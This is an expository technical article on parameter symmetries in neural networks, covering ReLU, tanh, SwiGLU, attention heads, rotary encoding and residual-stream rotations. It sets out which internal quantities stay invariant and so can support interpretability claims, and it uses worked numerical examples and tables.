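# Which internal quantities of a neural network are meaningful, given the symmetries of its parameters

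## Why the same network can be written in many ways

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does some task well, such as recognising images or continuing a text. To learn how a trained network does its task, researchers can examine its weights and the intermediate results it computes between input and output. However, many settings of the weights give exactly the same output for every input, and the intermediate results can differ from one setting to another. A number taken from inside a network may therefore describe only one of the many ways to write that network, rather than the function it computes.

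### What is inside a network

The basic component is the hidden unit, or neuron. A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Common choices are relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The result is the unit's activation, which the next stage of the network multiplies by the unit's outgoing weight. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations, listed in order, form a vector. The activations depend on the input, even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

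Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, combine such layers with attention heads. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of width d, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. An attention head moves information from one token to another. It turns the vector x of one token into a query W_Q x and the vector y of another into a key W_K y, and the inner product of the query and key, xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y, is the pair's score. The higher the score, the more of the vector W_O W_V y the head adds to the first token's residual stream. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V have d_h rows and d columns, and W_O has d rows and d_h columns, where d_h is the inner width of the head and normally much smaller than d. Without biases or position-dependent rotations, the head depends on its four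 matrices only through the query–key product W_Qᵀ W_K and the output–value product W_O W_V.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what these parts do. They may claim that a unit responds to pictures of dogs, that a direction in the residual stream stands for a concept, or that one head matters more than another. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that such work assumes the weights or activities within one layer reveal something about the computation of the whole network. Even a network with two hidden units shows where this assumption can fail.

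### Two units and one function

Consider the function

f(x) = 3·relu(2x) − relu(−x).

A small ReLU network has one input, one output, two hidden units and no biases. The first unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, written (2, 3) for short. The second unit is (−1, −1). For positive x only the first unit is active, and f(x) = 6x. For negative x only the second is active, and f(x) = x. The graph is a line that bends at zero.

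Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes its weights from (2, 3) to (20, 0.3). The output stays the same for every x because relu(10z) = 10·relu(z), so 0.3·relu(20x) = 3·relu(2x). Swapping the two units, so that (−1, −1) comes first and (20, 0.3) second, also leaves the output unchanged, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter.

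Suppose two researchers each receive one of these versions. The first correctly reports that unit 1 has the larger incoming weight, because 2 is larger in size than −1. The second finds that unit 1 has the smaller one, because the units are swapped. Rescaling alone could have produced the same disagreement, since writing the first unit as (0.2, 30) also leaves f unchanged but makes its incoming weight the smaller of the two. Both researchers could agree, however, that some unit active for positive x has an in–out product (incoming weight times outgoing weight) of 6. Rescaling multiplies one weight by a positive number and divides the other by it, so it changes neither the product nor the inputs for which the unit is active. Swapping changes only the unit's position in the list, which doesn't affect whether such a unit exists.

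### Symmetries, orbits and three kinds of quantity

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. This is the strictest of several definitions. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also covers changes that preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on particular data. A symmetry group is a set of symmetries in which applying any two members in succession gives another member, and each member has an inverse. Rescalings and reorderings of hidden units form such a group. Real architectures have other symmetry groups, which depend on the nonlinearity and on how the parts are connected.

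The orbit of a network is the set of all weight settings reachable from it through a given symmetry group. The two-unit network has four weights, so each version is a point in four-dimensional space. Its orbit under rescaling and reordering contains every pair of units of the form (2c, 3/c) and (−k, −1/k), where c and k are any positive numbers, together with the same pairs in the opposite order. These points form two separate curved surfaces, one for each order. Rescaling moves a network along its surface, and swapping the units moves it to the other surface. Orbits grow quickly with network size. For a layer of d relu units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d independent scaling factors and d! orderings, which is more than 3.6 million orderings for ten units.

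An *invariant quantity* of a network has the same value everywhere on an orbit. One example is the in–out product of the unit that is active for positive x.

A *covariant quantity* changes by a known rule when a symmetry is applied. The vector of hidden activations is an example. At x = 1, it is (2, 0) in the original network and (0, 20) after the rescaling and the swap. Anyone who knows which symmetry connects the two versions can convert one vector into the other. The outgoing weights change from (3, −1) to (−1, 0.3). Because the rescaling multiplies the first unit's activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10, the unit contributes 6 to the output in both versions (3·2 and 0.3·20). A direction in activation space is also covariant. It can carry real information, as long as the researcher converts everything that refers to it by the same rule.

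A *coordinate-dependent quantity* is a number that changes along the orbit, as does any conclusion drawn from it, although the function stays the same. The rank of unit 1 by incoming weight is one example. A less obvious example is the size of a gradient, the rate at which the output or the training loss changes as a weight changes. For positive x, the derivative of f with respect to the first unit's incoming weight is 3x when the unit is (2, 3) and 0.3x when it is (20, 0.3). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes the same effect in attention heads. Multiplying W_Q by a number c and dividing W_K by c leaves every output of the model unchanged, but it divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. The right choice of c can make the head's gradient arbitrarily large. Some practitioners treat a large gradient as a sign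 that a head is important, but the gradient's size depends partly on c.

Labels such as "invariant" and "coordinate-dependent" are relative to a group of symmetries, so leaving the group unnamed can easily lead to mistakes. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) questions whether single units can be interpreted at all. Unit 37 of some network may represent a particular grandmother's face, but completely equivalent networks may have no single unit that does. Having one unit for the face would then be an accident of how training started. This argument needs a symmetry that mixes units. A purely linear layer has such symmetries, since the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of its activations. With relu units, most mixings change the function, because the relu of a sum is generally not the sum of the relus, and the notebook acknowledges that nonlinearities complicate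 the argument. Under reordering and rescaling alone, the face may be represented by unit 12 instead of unit 37, and on a different scale, but a single unit still represents it. "One unit represents this face" is therefore invariant under reordering and rescaling, but coordinate-dependent under the larger group that also mixes units.

### Invariant under the group, or determined by the function

A quantity that the symmetries leave unchanged can still differ between networks that compute the same function. In the two-unit network, for example, we can replace the unit (2, 3) with two units, (2, 1) and (2, 2). Together they contribute relu(2x) + 2·relu(2x) = 3·relu(2x), the same as before. But their in–out products are 2 and 4, and no unit now has a product of 6.

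| Version of the network | Units (incoming, outgoing) | Unit 1 has the largest incoming weight | Some unit active for positive x has product 6 | Products of the units active for positive x add up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3), (−1, −1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescaled and swapped | (−1, −1), (20, 0.3) | no | yes | yes |
| First unit split | (2, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) | no, a tie | no | yes |

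The split network has three units and the original has two. To compare them within the same architecture, we can give the original a third unit, (1, 0), whose outgoing weight of zero keeps it from affecting the output. Both networks still compute f. Rescaling and reordering units can change the order of the in–out products but not their values. The products are 6, 1 and 0 in the original and 2, 4 and 1 in the split network, so no combination of rescalings and reorderings turns one network into the other, which means they lie on different orbits.

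Nor is there anything special about 2 and 4. Any two numbers that add up to 6 will do, including 106 and −100, which the units (2, 53) and (2, −50) provide. A researcher who looked at the second of these on its own would say that it pulls the output down steeply for positive x, and would be right about the unit, although f rises there with slope 6. Theiss and colleagues call units of this kind a duplicate-neuron group: they share their incoming weights and bias, and their outgoing weights add up to those of the single unit that they replace. (They count splitting a unit, and adding idle ones, among the symmetries, so an "orbit" in their paper contains more than the reorderings and rescalings of one network.)

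If the function determines a quantity, that quantity has the same value in every network that computes the function, so it is invariant under every symmetry group. The sum in the last column of the table is an example, since it is the slope of f for positive x. Invariance under a particular group is a weaker property. It guarantees that the function determines the quantity only if the group can turn any weight setting for a function into any other setting for the same function. Zhao and colleagues call such a group complete.

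The weaker property may still be worth having. The split network uses two units for positive x, and reordering or rescaling its units doesn't change this. It is a fact about how the network computes its output, but it can't be determined from the function alone. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should make claims of this kind.

How often networks compute the same function without lying on the same orbit depends partly on spare capacity. With only two units and no biases, a network that computes f, which has a slope of 6 on the right and 1 on the left, needs one unit with a positive incoming weight and one with a negative incoming weight. The incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 6 in the first unit and 1 in the second, so all two-unit versions lie on a single orbit. A third unit allows versions on different orbits. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls rescaling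 and reordering universal symmetries, which work at every setting of the weights, and calls a split an accidental equivalence, which is available only at particular settings.

Researchers studied these symmetries long before the current interest in interpretability. Hecht-Nielsen began the search in 1990, and in 1993 Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that the reorderings and sign flips of units in tanh networks form a group. Flipping the sign of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Kůrková and Kainen extended the analysis to a wider class of nonlinearities in 1994.

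For tanh networks with one hidden layer, we know exactly which weight settings compute the same function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if no smaller network computes the function, all equivalent settings are related by reordering units and flipping signs. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, worked out the remaining case, in which some unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if its incoming weight and bias equal those of another unit, possibly with the sign reversed. The equivalent weight settings then form one connected set. Another unit's contribution can be shifted gradually to a redundant unit without changing the network's output, so a continuous path connects even two settings that differ by a swap of units.

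The gap may matter even though randomly chosen weights almost never produce a redundant network of this exact kind. Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not choose weights at random and may favour solutions that need fewer units than are available.

Two relu networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling of their units turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit relu(ax + b), which outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1. No rescaling turns one setting into the other. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two, so no symmetry that acts on a single layer can connect them. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*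 (2023), use the term "hidden symmetries" for equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling, and prove that a sizeable set of weights (one of positive measure) has none. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments in the same paper also show that a network is less likely to have hidden symmetries if its layers are wider, and more likely if it has more layers.

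## Which changes of the weights leave the function unchanged

In most symmetries of a standard network, some weights change the vector that one part of the network passes to the next, and later weights undo the change. Whether they can undo it depends on the operations in between. An elementwise nonlinearity allows very few such changes, whereas the inner product in an attention head allows multiplication by any invertible matrix.

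### Hidden units

A hidden layer computes W_out σ(z), where z = W_in x + b and σ applies the same nonlinear function to every coordinate. Replacing W_in by A W_in and b by A b, for some invertible matrix A, changes the input of σ from z to Az. If some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, then replacing W_out by W_out B⁻¹ cancels B and leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues state this condition for a general group and derive the familiar cases from it.

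Without a nonlinearity, any invertible A works, with B = A. Reorderings work for every elementwise σ, because applying the same function to each coordinate before or after reordering them gives the same result. Relu also allows the positive rescalings of the two-unit example, and tanh allows sign flips because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU, the smooth relative of relu used in GPT-2, allows only reorderings.

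Rotations generally fail the condition. For example, rotating the inputs of two relu units by 45 degrees turns (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2). At z = (0, −1), both original units output 0, so Bσ(z) is 0 for every B. The rotated input is (1/√2, −1/√2), so the first unit now outputs 1/√2. No change to the outgoing weights can compensate for this.

The same reasoning determines which matrices A are possible for a relu layer. Whenever no coordinate of z is positive, σ(z) is 0, so σ(Az) must also be 0, which means Az has no positive coordinate. So no entry of A can be negative. The inverse of A is also a symmetry, because it undoes one, so it can't have negative entries either. The only matrices that meet both conditions have exactly one positive entry in each row and column, with zeros elsewhere. These matrices reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors.

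Many recent language models use a different hidden layer, SwiGLU, which has two incoming matrices. It computes W_down (silu(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each unit's output is proportional to its entry in W_up x, so we can multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number, including a negative one, and divide the matching column of W_down by the same number without changing the function. We can't rescale the rows of W_gate this way because silu(cz) is not a constant multiple of silu(z). Reordering the units still leaves the function unchanged if we apply the same reordering to the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down.

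In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) rotate activations to spread a few very large values over many coordinates, which makes it easier to store the numbers with fewer bits. In attention heads, they can merge the rotation of the value vectors into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. A SwiGLU layer lacks this rotation symmetry, so they can merge only the reverse rotation, into W_down. The model has to compute the forward rotation on every pass, which added 3.2 to 5.1 percent to the layer's running time at the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B.

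### Attention heads

An attention head has no elementwise nonlinearity between its query and key matrices. Only the score, the inner product of query and key, goes through softmax, the function that turns a token's list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For any invertible A with d_h rows and columns, we can make the replacements

W_Q → A W_Q and W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The query–key product becomes W_Qᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ W_K, which is W_Qᵀ W_K again. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c, as in Kim's example, is the special case in which A is c times the identity.

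Value vectors pass through a weighted average, which is linear, so replacing W_V by B W_V and W_O by W_O B⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible B. A and B can be chosen independently, and separately for each head. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, as long as each head's four matrices stay together. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a single neuron whose scale factor is replaced by an arbitrary invertible matrix.

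*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) describes this freedom too narrowly. It multiplies W_Q and W_K by the same matrix S, which preserves inner products only if S is a rotation or reflection. In a head of width 64, such matrices form a family of 2,016 dimensions. Multiplying W_K by the inverse transpose of S instead allows any invertible S, a family of 4,096 dimensions.

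The most ambitious result on attention comes from Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*. ("Gauge" is the physicists' word for a redundancy in how a theory describes a system.) For a layer with H heads and no position-dependent rotations, they prove that the symmetries are exactly one invertible A and one invertible B per head, together with the reorderings of the heads. The proof has three main steps:

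- finding all infinitesimally small symmetries;
- showing that two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads;
- showing that the query–key change and the value–output change cannot depend on each other.

The theorem requires projection matrices of full column rank and head-wise attention controllability. Going by its name, the second property concerns how freely inputs can control each head's attention.

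Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group left the outputs the same to machine precision, which confirms that they are symmetries. Transformations outside the group caused large errors, but this excludes only the ones tested, so the claim that there are no other symmetries depends on the proof.

They report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model of 110 million parameters. A model of this size usually has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of width 64. Each head contributes 64² dimensions for A and 64² for B, so the total is 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, or about 1.1 percent of the parameters. Reorderings don't add to this count because they change the weights in separate jumps rather than continuously.

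GPT-2's attention layers also have biases, which allow changes outside the group that leave the function unchanged. A key bias b_K adds the same amount, (W_Q x + b_Q)ᵀ b_K, to every score of the token with vector x. Softmax does not change when the same amount is added to all its inputs, so the key bias has no effect on the output. Adding a vector v to the value bias adds W_O v to the head's output for every token, because the attention weights sum to 1, and subtracting W_O v from the layer's output bias cancels this. In the smallest GPT-2, these two kinds of change have 128 dimensions per head, or 18,432 in total.

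### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the LLaMA and Qwen models use, makes an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own rate. If Θ_m denotes the rotation at position m, the score between tokens at positions m and n is

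xᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_mᵀ Θ_n W_K y = xᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_{n−m} W_K y.

Applying A and A⁻ᵀ as before now puts Aᵀ Θ_{n−m} A⁻ᵀ in the middle. The score stays the same for all inputs and all distances only if A commutes with every one of these rotations. Because the pairs turn at different rates, A cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, the only invertible matrices that commute with the rotations are rotations combined with a change of scale, which have two free parameters, an angle and a scale factor. A 64-dimensional head has 32 pairs, so its query–key freedom falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the same reduction in general form, from d_h² to d_h.

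In practice, we can rotate a pair of query coordinates and the matching pair of key coordinates by the same angle, and multiply the query pair by some factor while dividing the key pair by it. With one angle and one factor for each of the 32 pairs, a head of this width has 64 dimensions of query–key freedom. Bento and Seabra get 32 because they count only the angles. The value–output freedom keeps its 4,096 dimensions, since RoPE does not act on the values. For the 12-layer model above, the total would drop from 1,179,648 to 144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040.

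Many recent models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several query heads share the same keys and values. The heads in a group must use the same A because they share W_K, and the same B because they share a value matrix. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups therefore has 8 free choices of A and 8 of B, compared with 32 of each in ordinary attention. Swapping heads within a group, or swapping whole groups, leaves the function unchanged, but moving a single head to another group would give it different keys and values. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that one A and one B per group account for all equivalent settings near a given one. They assume that every matrix has full rank, that all the query–key products differ, and that there is no rotary encoding. With RoPE, each group's A must also commute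 with the rotations.

### The residual stream

The changes so far each stay inside one layer, but the residual stream allows a change that runs through the whole model. We can multiply the residual stream of every token by an invertible d × d matrix R if we also adjust the weights to compensate. Every matrix that reads from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and the final unembedding, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token) gets R⁻¹ on its right. Every matrix that writes to the stream (the token embedding, W_O and W_out) gets R on its left, as do the biases added to the stream. All layers must use the same R because each layer adds its result to the vector it received. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that each layer could have its own R if every skip connection, the path that carries the old vector past a layer, contained its own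 matrix.

François and Ravera write that MLPs (the hidden layers of a transformer), LayerNorm and biases all depend on a chosen coordinate system in the residual stream, and they treat all three as breaking its symmetry. We can test this on a hidden layer with a single relu unit in a stream of width 2. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the unit's reading weights are (1, 2) and its writing weights are (5, 0). The unit receives 3 + 8 = 11, and the new stream is (3, 4) + 11·(5, 0) = (58, 4). A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3), the reading weights to (−2, 1) and the writing weights to (0, 5). The unit again receives 8 + 3 = 11, and the new stream is (−4, 3) + 11·(0, 5) = (−4, 58), which is the original result, (58, 4), after the same quarter turn.

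This works for any number of units and any nonlinearity, because (W_in R⁻¹)(Rx) = W_in x, so the inputs to the hidden units, where the nonlinearity acts, do not change. François and Ravera are right that a layer with fixed weights gives a different result when its input rotates, but a parameter symmetry can also change the weights. They already let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O compensate for a rotation. If W_in, W_out, the embedding and the unembedding compensate too, their change of basis is an exact symmetry of the parameters. Biases do not prevent this, since the hidden bias stays the same and the output bias rotates with the stream.

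The normalisation layers restrict R. Before a layer reads the stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division commutes with any rotation or reflection, because these preserve length, but not with a general invertible matrix. The gains do not commute with most rotations, because they stretch particular coordinates. We can remove the gains without changing the function by multiplying each column of the following weight matrices by the matching gain and setting all gains to 1. R can then be any matrix in O(d).

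LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing, and adds a learned shift after applying the gains. The shift can be folded into the biases of the next matrices. The subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so R has to preserve that direction. The allowed choices of R essentially form O(d−1), the group of rotations and reflections of the directions perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). For d = 768 this group has 293,761 dimensions, only 767 fewer than O(768).

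LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to all d coordinates of anything a layer writes has no effect on the output if every later layer that reads the stream normalises it first. Multiplying the entire stream by a positive constant also has no effect, except through the tiny number that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in GPT-2's parameters, 1,179,648 from the attention heads and 293,761 from the residual stream. His derivation does not track the LayerNorm gains through the model, but moving them into the next weights fills most of this gap. The last LayerNorm is harder to handle because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next one. Its gains can move into the scoring matrix only if that matrix is separated from the embedding. Otherwise, most rotations of the residual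 stream are not symmetries of GPT-2.

Wang and Wang describe the symmetry group of a full model as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. A rotation that must be the same in all layers does not fit into such a product, so their description can be complete only for a stack of layers whose embedding and unembedding stay fixed. Methods for compressing language models already rely on this shared rotation. Bento and Seabra explain that one such method, SliceGPT, makes trained models sparser and uses the fact that orthogonal transformations of the weights leave the output unchanged.

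### What "complete" covers

Each theorem that proves a symmetry group complete, meaning that the group connects all weight settings with the same function, applies only to a particular component under particular conditions. The clearest example is the theorem for a single attention layer without position encoding in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024). It requires that heads are no wider than the residual stream, that the query–key and output–value products have the full rank their size allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same query–key product. Two layers that meet these conditions give the same output on all sequences of all lengths if and only if they differ only by one A and one B per head and a reordering of the heads.

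The proof starts from the fact that if several heads have different query–key products and their outputs add up to zero on every input, then each head's output–value product must be zero. When two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives such a sum, so each head of the first must have a partner in the second with the same two products. A matrix of rank d_h determines its two factors up to an invertible matrix, and A and B are the invertible matrices for the two products.

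If these conditions fail, more changes of the weights can leave the function unchanged. For example, if two heads have the same query–key product, they have the same attention pattern, and only the sum of their output–value products affects the output. The two output–value products can then change as long as their sum stays the same, much as a hidden unit can be split in two. If a column of W_O is zero, the matching row of W_V can take any value, because it is multiplied by zero. Tran and colleagues argue that randomly initialised weights satisfy the conditions, but training may lead to weights that don't.

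For a whole transformer block, they give a group of symmetries but do not claim it is complete. The group combines the attention group with permutations of the hidden units and of the residual stream's coordinates. It omits the positive rescalings that the block's ReLU units allow, and the rotations of the residual stream that become possible once the normalization gains are folded into the adjacent weight matrices.

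Nguyen and Montúfar explain when results about single layers combine into a result about the whole network. The network's function must determine the function of each part, a condition they call compositional identifiability. A product of two matrices fails this condition because W₂W₁ does not determine W₁. A transformer whose embedding and unembedding can change also fails it, because rotating the residual stream by R turns a layer f into a different function, x ↦ R f(R⁻¹x), without changing the model's output. Their theorem for grouped-query attention is local, so it covers small continuous changes around one weight setting but not reorderings of heads.

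A group of symmetries that is complete for almost all weights can still miss changes that preserve the function only at special weights. For example, flipping the sign of a relu unit's input normally changes the function, because relu(−z) = relu(z) − z, which adds the term −z. But the extra terms from two flips can add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. This happens with relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which equals relu(−x) − relu(1 − x) + 1 for every x. No reordering or positive rescaling of the units relates these two versions, and the extra terms no longer add up to a constant if one outgoing weight changes slightly.

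Relu units that never switch between active and inactive allow much larger families of weight changes. A comment under the online post *PSA*, which discusses symmetries of the training loss, describes two kinds of such units. A dead unit outputs 0 for every input that reaches it, so its outgoing weights can take any value. Relu has no effect on an always-active unit, so a group of these units behaves like a linear layer. An invertible matrix can then mix them, including by the rotations that the nonlinearity had ruled out. The mixed units must also stay active, which the comment doesn't mention. Any matrix close enough to the identity meets this requirement if every unit's input stays well above zero.

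Some changes of the weights preserve the output only because a unit is always active or always inactive, and whether these count as parameter symmetries depends on which inputs can occur. If a unit reads unrestricted inputs through weights that are not all zero, some inputs activate it and others switch it off. If it reads the output of RMSNorm with the gains set to 1, its d-dimensional input vectors have length at most √d, so a bias larger than √d times the length of its weight vector keeps it active for every possible input. If a unit is inactive only on the texts a researcher has collected, changing its outgoing weights preserves the output on those texts but may change it on any other text.

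Symmetries that depend on the data can be very large. Zhao and colleagues describe a two-layer network whose hidden vector is never zero. For a single input, after any invertible change of the incoming weights, the outgoing weights can be adjusted to keep the output the same, because the second layer only has to map one new hidden vector to one old output. The same holds for any set of inputs whose hidden vectors are linearly independent before and after the change. A wide layer can therefore have many weight settings that agree on a small test set and differ elsewhere, so agreement on the test set is weak evidence that two networks lie on the same orbit.

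The table lists the symmetries of each component that hold for all values of its weights. For the residual stream, the learned gains are set to 1. S_n stands for the reorderings of n items. GL(n) and O(n) count as continuous here, although each contains reflections that no continuous path connects to the identity.

| Component | Change of the weights | Group | Discrete or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
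| Any elementwise layer with n units | reorder the units | S_n | discrete |
| Relu units | incoming weights and bias times c > 0, outgoing weights divided by c | one positive number per unit | continuous |
| Tanh units | flip the signs of incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | one sign per unit | discrete |
| SwiGLU units | row of W_up times c ≠ 0, column of W_down divided by c | one nonzero number per unit | continuous, with sign flips |
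| Queries and keys, without RoPE | W_Q → A W_Q, W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K | GL(d_h) per head | continuous |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | the same, with A a rotation and scaling of each pair | d_h/2 angles and d_h/2 factors per head | continuous |
| Values and outputs | W_V → B W_V, W_O → W_O B⁻¹ | GL(d_h) per head | continuous |
| Grouped-query attention | the same changes of queries, keys, values and outputs | one A and one B per group of heads | continuous |
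| H attention heads | reorder the heads | S_H; with grouped queries, only within groups and among whole groups | discrete |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | multiply by R everywhere | O(d), once per model | continuous |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | multiply by R everywhere, preserving (1, …, 1) | O(d−1), once per model | continuous |

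## Quantities that survive the symmetries

Enlarging a symmetry group can remove quantities from the list of invariants but never add any. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn that a group can also be too small, because artifacts of the coordinates can then be mistaken for properties of the network. They argue that any claim about a model should hold under at least the coordinate changes that its architecture allows.

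### Reordering and rescaling units

The in–out product extends to relu units with many inputs and outputs. If a unit has incoming weight vector a, bias b and outgoing weight vector c, rescaling preserves the product of any outgoing weight with any incoming weight or with the bias.

The products alone do not determine the unit. With one input and no bias, the weights (a, c) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have the product 1, but the first unit is active for positive x and the second for negative x. The unit's whole contribution to the next layer, c·relu(aᵀx + b) as a function of x, is also invariant, and it determines the unit up to rescaling unless it is zero everywhere.

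In a deeper relu network, we can follow a path from an input to an output through one unit per layer and multiply the weights along it. Rescaling a unit on the path multiplies one weight and divides the next by the same number, so the product doesn't change.

Reordering the units preserves these quantities only as an unordered list, which still determines values such as the largest in–out product. Reorderings are the only symmetries of GELU units, so their individual weights are also preserved, up to the order of the units.

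### Products of attention matrices

The symmetries of an attention head preserve less of each individual matrix. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A can change every entry and preserves only the row space of W_Q, the part of the residual stream from which the head can build queries. The symmetries also preserve the query–key and output–value products, which combine the four matrices in pairs. When both products have rank d_h, they determine every quantity that the changes by A and B leave unchanged.

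The query–key product has far more entries than the head has degrees of freedom. For d = 768 and d_h = 64, W_Q and W_K contain 98,304 weights, and the choice of A accounts for 4,096 of them. This leaves 94,208 independent numbers, while the product has 589,824 entries. François and Ravera note that the rank of the product cannot exceed d_h. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that the redundant share of the weights falls from one half in a single full-width head to 1/(2H) with H heads, or 1/24 with twelve. Morrow suggests that this may partly explain why multiple heads work well, but the paper's experiments are small and confirm only the redundancy, not its effect on performance.

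The products entered circuit analysis, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its weights, through Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They rewrote each head in terms of the two products alone, one for where it reads and one for what it writes. In a one-layer model without hidden units, they also multiplied both products by the token embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U, which gives

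W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E and W_U W_O W_V W_E.

Each matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. Its rows and columns refer to tokens, and no change to the weights can alter which tokens those are, so the individual entries stay the same even under a change of basis in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues read these entries and found that most heads copy tokens. They also found errors that follow from the factored form. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

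The attention pattern, the list of weights that softmax assigns to the tokens of a given text, is another invariant. It contains less information than the scores, because adding a constant to all of a query token's scores doesn't change the softmax output. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) counts one such free shift for every query token and head. Elhage and colleagues warn that query–key entries aren't comparable between different query vectors, and this free shift is one reason to be careful with such comparisons.

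Rotary encoding shrinks the group and so leaves more invariants. Let G(Δ) = W_Qᵀ Θ_Δ W_K be the matrix that scores two tokens at distance Δ. If pair k of the head's coordinates turns at rate ω_k, then

G(Δ) = Σ_k [cos(ω_k Δ) S_k + sin(ω_k Δ) T_k].

S_k is the product of the two query rows of pair k with its two key rows, and T_k is the same product with a 90° rotation inserted between the query and key rows. The changes that RoPE allows preserve each S_k and T_k separately. Without RoPE, only the sum of the S_k, W_Qᵀ W_K, would be preserved. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves in its main theorem that the changes RoPE allows, together with the free choice of B and the reordering of heads, account for all the symmetries of RoPE attention.

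Yao and colleagues show why inner products between two queries are not invariant without RoPE. If A multiplies all queries by c, the inner product of any two is multiplied by c², so only an inner product of zero stays the same for every c.

### Lengths, angles and eigenvalues

A rotation or reflection R of the residual stream turns every token's vector x into Rx and preserves all inner products between tokens. The Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is x_iᵀx_j, is therefore invariant under O(d). It loses only the choice of axes, because two lists of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ by a single rotation or reflection. François and Ravera propose using it in place of the vectors, since row i describes token i by its inner products with every token in the text. They also build "dressed" variables on the same idea.

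*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) likewise recommends reporting the lengths of hidden vectors, the cosines between them and the angles between the subspaces they span. Other symmetries of normalised models can change some of these quantities. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive constant changes all lengths but no cosine. With LayerNorm, a layer can also add the same number to every coordinate without affecting the output. This changes the cosines unless we first subtract each vector's mean. The vectors must also come from the stream itself, because moving the learned gains into the next weights changes the vectors that leave the normalisation layer.

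Without normalisation layers, as in the simplified models of Elhage and colleagues, R can be any invertible matrix. The Gram matrix then does not survive, since doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and changes its squared length from 25 to 52. Products of something written to the stream with something that reads from it do survive, such as the "virtual weights" W_in W_out between the hidden units of two different layers, because (W_in R⁻¹)(R W_out) = W_in W_out.

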